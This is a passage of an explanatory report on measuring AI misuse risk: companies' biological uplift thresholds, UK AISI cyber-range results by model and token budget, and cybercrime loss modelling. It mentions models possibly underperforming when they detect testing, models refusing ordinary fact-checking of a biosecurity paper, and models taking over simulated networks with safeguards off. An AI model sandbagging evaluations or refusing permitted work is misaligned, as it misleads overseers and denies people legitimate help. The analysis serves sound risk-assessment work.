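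To apply the trial results to a real threat, an assessor has to extrapolate from paid students to terrorists, from a harmless virus to a dangerous one, and from old models to new ones. There is no agreed method for any of these steps. The reanalysis does give a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, which give better advice at a point where many people went wrong.

The link is unlikely to stay stable for a year, as models improve and people get better at using them. The METR post accepts this delay where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after bad trial results, but not where a release is irreversible. The baseline should last longer, since novices with only the internet will probably perform about as well in 2027 as they did in 2025. The post suggests that a later trial might find AI adding 15 percentage points, raising completion from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a rise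 that large takes about 80 people per group, so a repeat trial of roughly the same size as the original could detect it.

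## Biological thresholds at AI companies: how the lines were drawn

AI companies release new models every few months, so they can't run an eight-week laboratory trial on each one before release. They use written tests, small trials and specialists' opinions to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's own policy, and add safeguards if they think it has. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and tried to turn them into one common limit. For biology, it concluded that nobody can yet state a defensible limit.

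### What each threshold asks

Each company has a lower threshold, which concerns help for people who are not experts.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and using them |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
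| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The thresholds are worded similarly enough that Anterola and colleagues think the companies could agree on a common version. But a model that helped a novice grow a known pathogen without usefully helping to release it could cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's is the closest to a risk threshold because it mentions expected harm. Applying it literally would require estimating how many people will attempt an attack.

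OpenAI compares the novice with someone who has the tools available in 2021. The fixed date stops a company from counting its rivals' latest models in the baseline, which would make its own model look harmless. But the comparison then measures everything AI has added since 2021, whereas a regulator might want to know what one more model adds.

None of the three thresholds contains a number. The companies have to decide what "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" mean each time they assess a model.

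Anthropic and OpenAI also each have an upper threshold. OpenAI's, called Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can do all the engineering without human help. Anthropic's, called CB-2, also concerns new weapons, and its wording changed in 2026. Google DeepMind has published no equivalent.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic first applied a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks at release. Anthropic described the step as provisional and precautionary.

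OpenAI did much the same that year. It treated *ChatGPT agent*, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology while saying it did "not have definitive evidence" of such an ability. It used the same phrase for GPT-5. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether Gemini was less capable or Google DeepMind was less cautious, because the companies have no common test that would settle it.

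"We can't rule it out" is an easy condition to meet, and once one model has met it, every more capable model will too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses this reasoning. It says that whether a model passes CB-1 is "difficult to say with full confidence", then notes that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already treated as passing. (The summary at the front states without qualification that the model has CB-1 capabilities.) The lower threshold therefore no longer distinguishes one new Anthropic model from another.

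Crossing the threshold does have practical consequences. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests as they arrive. It also restricts who can get exemptions, pays people to find ways around the safeguards, and guards the model against theft. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' traffic until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic introduced them.

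### The twofold signal

Anthropic's trials with experts provide the nearest thing to a numerical biological limit at any of the companies. Anthropic compared the scores of protocols that experts produced with and without a model's help, and decided beforehand that a doubling would count as a warning. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, raised them 1.97-fold. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

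The series consists of two ratios and one verbal judgement, which is too little to establish a steady climb towards the line followed by a fall. Anterola and colleagues also point out that the samples were small and that the ratios came without confidence intervals. Suppose, as an invented example, that each group had ten experts, the group without AI averaged 30 marks, the group with AI averaged 59, and individual marks typically varied by 15 either way. The ratio would be 1.97, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.8. A difference of 0.15 between two models would then mean very little, and a shortfall of 0.03 from the line would mean nothing.

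The fall may not be real either, because newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then perform below their ability.

A larger trial would fix the statistics, but it wouldn't show how doubling a protocol's marks changes its chance of working. A protocol that earns twice as many marks may be no more likely to work if it still contains one fatal mistake, while a rise from 90 marks to 95 may mean that the last fatal mistake has been corrected. A toxicologist choosing a limit can look up how many rats fell ill at each dose. Anthropic has no corresponding record of how often protocols with a given score succeed, and it could hardly create one for real weapons.

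### Rewriting the thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions named in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a biological threshold. The version in force by April kept both thresholds but no longer named the tests. It instead required "a compelling argument" that the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe had not significantly increased. The decision about whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore moved from the policy to that model's system card.

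Anthropic that year called safety "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind has likewise said that its framework will protect society only if other companies provide similar protection. This is a good reason for a company not to bind itself much more tightly than its rivals, but it doesn't explain why a company would stop naming its tests, since it can name them whatever its rivals decide.

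Anthropic's later remarks suggest a simpler explanation. It wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, because the threshold was not specific enough. Without a more specific threshold, Anthropic can't honestly name a test score that would show that a model had crossed it.

CB-2 had a worse problem because, as Anthropic conceded in the same card, its wording taken at face value already applied to Opus 4.7 and to "many models already" available. At the time, it covered models that significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic called the face-value interpretation "a very literal reading" that missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

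Under the updated threshold in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, a model crosses CB-2 only if it can stand in for the specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new version leaves out every other way a model might help.

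The change resembles what Roach and Rappaport found in workplace air limits, which matched industry's existing exposure levels more closely than the harm to workers. In Anthropic's defence, it publicly admitted the problem before changing the text, and the old wording was poor. The new wording is also easier to test, since researchers can compare specialists with generalists helped by the model.

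### The newest models

Anthropic's strongest models come in two versions. Claude Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky biology, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, which is close to what the old CB-2 described.

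Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with something like the comparison suggested by the new wording. Five teams, each pairing biologists with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included experts on plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had the experts, and the best team without such experts beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

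Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this exercise, but concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Both conclusions could be right, because an ordinary plant pathologist is not one of a handful of world-leading specialists, and five teams is a very small sample. But Anthropic had not stated beforehand how well the generalists would have to do for the model to reach CB-2.

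The same gap appears in the assessment of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results, in which graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 days for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but asked what number would have shown that it had.

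OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for each level. This is an advance, because Anterola and colleagues found in July that OpenAI had not yet turned its Critical threshold into published tests.

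Some of the new tests still have no threshold for concern. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of one test in which the model ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for worrying uplift on that test. In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards and found it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel.

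SecureBio, which tested the model independently before release, also found no sudden jump. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models. The most important finding was that, with the outer filters turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The fully protected versions had refused throughout.

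### From uplift to expected deaths

If a company had a precise figure for uplift, an assessor would convert it into deaths by applying the formula for expected harm with and without AI and taking the difference. The numbers below are invented and describe the world without AI.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
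| Deaths per success | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |

If AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, it adds as many expected deaths as there were before, which is anywhere from one to a million a year. If it also doubles the number of people who try, expected deaths are four times what they were without AI.

With the middle inputs, a 1.82-fold uplift would add 820 deaths a year and a 1.97-fold uplift would add 970. A very large trial could distinguish the two, but the difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about attempts, success rates and deaths, which no uplift trial of this kind would reduce.

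### Why there is no common biological limit yet

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula. They break the probability of success into six stages, from planning an attack to avoiding detection, and multiply the stages' probabilities, as DHS did with its event tree.

Some stages mostly require information, and others require materials, equipment or practical skill. Suppose, to simplify, that a novice has a 50% chance of getting the information right and then a 1% chance of doing everything else. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. An AI model that supplied perfect information would raise it to 1%, and 99 out of 100 novices would still fail at the practical work.

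Anterola and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are beginning to make the practical stages easier as well. They also borrow the researcher Luca Righetti's idea of layered barriers, several of which AI might lower at once. An attacker can also pass some stages by more than one route. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 27%, so a model that included only one route would understate the risk almost threefold.

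They then describe the common limit they would like. Specialists would estimate AI's effect at each stage as a range, and a computer would repeatedly draw values from those ranges and combine them. Stricter safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset increase in the chance of success, such as a doubling. The uplift would also have to come mainly from the practical stages, because AI models already score near the maximum on tests of the informational ones.

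The last condition is questionable. In the example above, better information alone doubled the chance of success, which doubles expected deaths regardless of which stage improved. The condition makes sense only if most novices would have found the same information without the model, and a model's near-perfect score on a knowledge test doesn't show how many would have.

The limit can't be applied yet because nobody has published the estimates it needs. RAND compared people planning attacks with and without AI, but it scored whole plans, so its results don't give a probability for each stage. Anthropic's expert trials come closest to covering the full sequence, but outsiders can't repeat them. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU.

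Test scores can't fill the gap. The best candidate is the Virology Capabilities Test, which several companies use and on which no model is near full marks, but it covers only one of the six stages. Experts average about 22% on it. GPT-4o had already passed them in 2024 with about 30%, and OpenAI rated that model below High. By September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was scoring 58%. An expert body could set a limit at any of these scores, but the test doesn't show which one corresponds to an unacceptable number of deaths.

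Anterola and colleagues' main objection is that none of the three inputs has been observed in biology. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that their frequency is effectively zero, nobody has seen the full sequence succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Better methods can make specialists' estimates more careful, but there are no outcomes to check them against. The ICRP's 1977 estimate of radiation risk was several times too low, and it discovered the error because researchers kept counting deaths among the atomic bomb survivors. Without comparable data on biological attacks, an equally large error could go unnoticed indefinitely.

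This is largely right, though "unobserved" is too strong for some of the inputs. Epidemiologists have plenty of data on how natural outbreaks spread and kill, and Active Site's trial measured how often novices complete some of the harmless laboratory work. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, in the Washington Examiner, reports several cases in which, according to Anthropic, scientific researchers used its models for that purpose. These cases show that some people try, but not how often, because a company sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, and asking a chatbot for help is a long way from an attack. Attackers' decisions are still the weakest part of the calculation, as the National Research Council found when it reviewed the government's bioterrorism model in 2008.

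### The case for precaution

A company that waited for a validated estimate would have to wait until attacks had happened. It can loosen safeguards that it adds too early, but adding them too late may allow permanent damage.

A break-even calculation of the kind Gryphon used for laboratory theft makes the argument more precise. Suppose an AI model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, a success would kill a million people, and society would tolerate ten added deaths a year:

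1 percentage point × 1,000,000 = 10,000 added deaths per attempt

10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 attempts a year, or one every 1,000 years

The model would be acceptable without safeguards only if attempts were rarer than that, and nobody could be confident that they are. If a successful attempt would kill 10,000 people, the break-even rate is one attempt every ten years, and it is much harder to judge whether attempts are rarer than that. So when the possible harm is enormous, the argument for precaution doesn't depend on a forecast of attempts, but it weakens quickly as the harm shrinks.

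Many of the burdens of precaution fall on legitimate researchers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Turner, who studies biosecurity at the University of Virginia, met similar restrictions while writing *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review of how far test scores are from estimates of real risk. Turner tried to have AI agents check the paper's facts, but nearly every model refused, so Turner checked them by hand.

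Precaution also has no natural stopping point, which was the NRC's complaint about keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Anthropic applied extra biology safeguards to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged both to be below CB-2. The safeguards may well have been wise, but the threshold didn't trigger them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies already make many decisions in this grey area, and proposes keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks.

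Other proposals would make the companies' judgements easier to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, notes that companies use different methods, baselines and formats, and pay less attention to the versions they give trusted users. Its nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each threshold. Comparing the companies could still take a lot of work, because Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depended on labour-intensive evaluations, as *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out.

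A standard reporting format would have improved the expert trials with little extra effort. If Anthropic had published the number of participants and an interval with each ratio, readers could have judged whether 1.97 differed from 1.82. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported the same measure, an expert body could at least have ranked the three companies' models. The ranking would show whether one company was releasing a model that another would have held back, though not how many deaths to expect from any of them.

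### The five questions for biological thresholds

The companies express the dose as an amount of help, which has no unit, and describe it with words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Anthropic's twofold signal is a quantity, but only Anthropic can measure it.

The companies also define the harm loosely. "Catastrophic" and "severe" could mean a thousand deaths or ten million. California's SB 53 is more exact, since its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. The companies' thresholds are aimed at much larger attacks, so a limit based on those attacks could permit models that pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

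Most of the data come from written tests and from ratings by small groups of experts, who sometimes disagree widely. Three chemistry experts used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate the help Mythos 5.1 gave them. Two compared it to help from a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

There is no agreed method for extrapolating from these results to deaths. Toxicologists use a conventional factor of 100 at this step, but the companies rely on judgement. A conventional factor would be harder to defend here, because whether a capability measured in a test leads to deaths depends on other people's intentions as well as biology.

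The models, the tests and the thresholds all changed within 2026. Anthropic plans to retire its test of DNA screening evasion because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work. A company may have good reasons for each change, but an outsider comparing this year's verdict with last year's can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

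## Cyber ranges: attack success by model and computing budget

Anterola and colleagues proposed a common limit for cyber attacks, though they could not state one for biology. The evidence for cyber attacks is better because researchers can build an imitation of a company's network (a "cyber range"), tell an AI model to take it over, and count how often the whole attack succeeds.

### The 32-step network

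The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether the model could get in from outside.

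Folkerts and colleagues (2026) published the first results, and Anterola and colleagues presented them alongside later ones. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, except GPT-4o, which was limited to 10 million.

| Model | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
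| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview once, with 22 steps and six completions, but the two figures come from different versions of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the six completions came from a newer version it received after its April report. That version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the first version had never solved it. A threshold that a company applies only at a model's release could miss an improvement like this. AISI also retested GPT-5.5 and counted three completions instead of two.

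AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

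AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the public versions would not perform like this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it did not give them login details. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can break into one. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens.

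### The computing budget as a dose

The closest thing to a dose-response curve in AI risk research comes from Folkerts and colleagues. They found that progress through The Last Ones, a cyber range, rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same amount of progress. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and they saw no plateau.

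Anterola and colleagues describe the gain as one in the probability of success. But no model had completed the range when Folkerts and colleagues wrote, so what rose was the number of steps. Suppose a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and gains the full 59%:

10 steps × 59% = 5.9 more steps for ten times the tokens

5.9 ÷ 3.32 doublings = about 1.8 steps per doubling

If the trend continued, this model would need about 54 billion tokens to finish all 32 steps, more than 500 times the largest budget AISI tried on the range. Better models have made more difference than bigger budgets. With the same 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps, and Mythos Preview, released five months later, completed 22.

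Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found a similar curve on shorter tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained much less from a larger budget.

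The curve may flatten at larger budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models of every period, although that number keeps growing. Testers who report no plateau may have stopped before reaching it. In a later AISI study, described by The Decoder, extra computing helped most where a model could check its own work, for instance by testing whether an attack had succeeded, while on medical questions every model reached its plateau within the standard budget.

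In a toxicologist's terms, the model is the substance and the token budget is the dose. Mythos Preview can do far more with a million tokens than GPT-4o can, so each model needs its own dose-response curve. A threshold based on success rate is incomplete unless it also specifies a token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If its success rate rises by the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, it passes 20% at about 14 million tokens, so a developer could stay under a 20% limit by testing with only 10 million.

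An attacker can use more tokens than a test allows, so a test's token limit doesn't cap exposure the way a radiation limit caps a worker's dose. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose one model succeeds 20% of the time at $50 an attempt and another succeeds 5% of the time at $5 an attempt. The first costs $250 per success and the second $100. Only the first model would exceed a limit set at a 10% success rate, even though the second is the cheaper way to attack.

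### What ten attempts can show

GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which suggests a success rate of 20%, but the result is compatible with any rate from about 2.5% to 56% (the usual 95% interval). If the true rate were 2.5%, ten attempts would yield two or more successes only about one time in 40, and if it were 56%, they would yield two or fewer about as rarely.

| Completions | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
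|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

Anterola and colleagues give the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but ten failures are too few to establish that. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker than its 15 failures suggest, because AISI continued only five of those attempts beyond 10 million tokens. The later version of Mythos Preview had six completions and the first version had three, but these counts alone don't show that the later version was better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur about 37% of the time. The stronger evidence for an improvement is that only the later version solved Cooling Tower.

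More attempts would narrow these intervals cheaply. Estimating a 20% success rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 attempts. At $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, they would cost about $42,000 in model usage, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's trial of novices in a laboratory. But they would measure the model's success rate on only one network. Learning how it does on networks in general requires testing it on more of them, and Zero Energy alone took AISI five months to build.

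### From the range to real networks

The Last Ones has no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so it doesn't test whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access once somebody noticed. It is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so a model has fewer ways in but also less network to navigate.

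Ranges also omit a criminal's decision about whether to attack and whom, because AISI gives the model a target and tells it what to do. That decision was the weakest part of the US government's bioterrorism model.

Results vary considerably between ranges. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes earlier tests in which an AI attacker, with no defender against it, compromised a simulated company of about 20 machines in a single session. On a simulated military intelligence exercise, it needed several sessions and mostly gained only partial control. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges from a different laboratory, found that leading models could already complete a "non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks, including some that required getting past defences on individual machines. So models can also carry out attacks on ranges other than AISI's, though their success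 rate may differ there.

Tests on real products are a step closer to real attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two of the models from the Zero Energy test on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The model that did better on the range also did better here, but the gap was much smaller than the one between failing every time and succeeding every time. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty grades may not match what is difficult for a model. AISI reports that it has also let models search a staging copy of its own research platform for weaknesses, and that they found several real ones. This shows that the skill carries over to a system that wasn't built as a test, although the models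 were working for the defenders.

Evidence from actual attacks is newer and harder to interpret. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. AI models had themselves entered real systems during tests that summer, mostly by basic means. On 3 November, Martin (2026) still found no matching rise in the exploitation of weaknesses (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

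The NCSC's description of those attacks doesn't fit a simple link between the best range scores and harm. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers gained speed and scale, whereas Zero Energy measures whether a model can find a new way through a well-built network. Scores for the strongest models may still give early warning of what cheap ones will do later. To test that, researchers would have to run the models criminals use on the same ranges and compare their scores with later attacks.

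### The five questions for cyber ranges

Tokens are easy to count, so cyber range tests have a better-defined dose than any of the biology trials. Token counts are comparable between testers only if they use the same model and the same software around it, and AISI says evaluators still don't consistently report their budgets.

The response measured in a cyber range is a model's progress through a simulated network, rather than actual harm. Early X-ray doctors likewise measured skin reddening, which was a poor guide to cancer risk.

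The data linking computing budget to progress on a cyber range are good and cheap to extend. But Anterola and colleagues had to rely on their own assumptions to convert the scores into financial losses, because no comparable data link progress on a range to losses at real companies.

Testers can extrapolate to a larger computing budget along the logarithmic curve, at least until it flattens, but they have no accepted way to extrapolate from a cyber range to a defended company. Irregular's results suggest that a single conversion factor wouldn't work, because GPT-6 Astra outperformed the older model by a factor of four on easy challenges and a factor of two on medium ones.

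The link between computing budget and attack success is changing quickly. AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Defenders will also change the link. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that a company can protect a system by using more tokens to find its weaknesses than attackers will use to exploit them. If he is right, the harm an attacker can do with a given budget depends partly on the defender's budget.

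### A yes-or-no trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of cyber limits. The lowest is any full completion of The Last Ones that is "distinguishable from zero", and a developer whose model reached it would have to add safeguards. The test would use 100 million tokens per attempt, with the surrounding software and number of attempts fixed in advance.

They prefer a yes-or-no line to a success rate such as 5% because a regulator would have to defend choosing 5% over 4% or 10%. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so the first completions marked a real change in what models could do. The line would also remain valid if every estimate of financial damage were wrong. The Delaney Clause has the same advantage for food additives.

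A shared threshold would also have applied equally to similar models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber risk in April 2026 and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did at least as well on the range, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for its results to trigger.

One completion is enough to meet the rule's requirement that the lower end of the 95% interval be above zero, even though the requirement is supposedly there to keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt. Acting on one completion is reasonable, since a model that can't complete the range won't do it by luck. But the rule can miss a model that succeeds only occasionally. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of completing the range at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50, so a developer that runs fewer attempts is less likely to trigger the safeguards. Limits based on the highest dose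 with no observed harm have the same fault. A stricter rule would presume that a model needs safeguards until testing puts the upper end of the interval below some level. For a level of 5%, that would take 72 failures in a row, and the regulator would again have to justify the choice of 5%.

The most obvious objection is that the trigger depends on one range. In April, Mythos Preview would have set it off on The Last Ones but not on Cooling Tower, where the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently replicated the results, and a developer could train a model to fail or succeed on a network it knew well. The objection is stronger when a model doesn't set off the trigger than when it does, because one completion proves that a model can take over at least one network on its own, while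 failure on The Last Ones is weak evidence that it would fail on others.

A regulator could use several ranges and keep some of them secret, but it would have to decide which ranges count and how hard they should be. A limit based on The Last Ones would have triggered safeguards in April, while one based on Zero Energy would not have triggered them for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Choosing the range therefore determines how strict the limit is, just as choosing a percentage would.

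## Cybercrime: estimating the losses an AI model would add

A test on a cyber range can show that a model is able to take over a network, but not how much money real companies would lose if criminals had the model. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation, published the fullest attempt so far to estimate those losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a general six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack. A workshop paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), presents this method as one of two main approaches in a very young field.

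### The six steps

1. Choose the scenarios. The modellers combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possibilities for cyber, and keep the ones that are realistic, common in past records and likely to change with AI. The nine that Murray and colleagues kept range from amateurs who trick firms into paying false invoices to states that steal secrets.

2. Break each scenario into numbers. These are the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the loss from each success. The chance of success is broken down further, using a standard catalogue of the stages of an attack called MITRE ATT&CK.

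3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the losses without AI, from surveys, incident reports and police records. An outside expert reviews each scenario. SaferAI tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent, and the reviewer objected to all three.

4. Choose key risk indicators, the measurable quantities that stand for an AI model's ability. Murray and colleagues used two public tests of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

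5. Estimate uplift. The modellers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a test. For each one, they ask experts what a number in the scenario would become if this were the hardest task an AI model could do and criminals had the model.

6. Combine the estimates by simulation, as DHS did for bioterrorism, with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

The fifth step produces what looks like a dose-response curve, with ability on one axis and a component of harm on the other. But its points are opinions rather than measurements like the tumour counts in the rat experiment.

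### Ransomware against small firms

In one of the nine scenarios, ten criminal groups break into small firms, copy their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimate that each group makes 200 attacks a year without AI. Nine stages of an attack can fail, from getting in to locking the files, and their most likely chances of success multiply to 6.4%:

60% × 50% × 70% × 85% × 65% × 90% × 90% × 85% × 80% = 6.4%

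A successful attack costs the firm about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. The total is roughly $0.8 million.

10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked this estimate against criminals' actual income. On these figures, the ten groups would collect about $21 million in ransoms. The groups have 100 members in total, out of perhaps 3,000 people in the same business. If the others earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in 2024. The match is encouraging, although an overestimate of the number of attacks could cancel an underestimate of their success. No such check was possible for biology, because nobody has a record of attackers'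 results.

### Nine people and a language model

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine accepted. They judged only the small-firm ransomware scenario, which required 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers online, led by experienced forecasters, and revised them separately.

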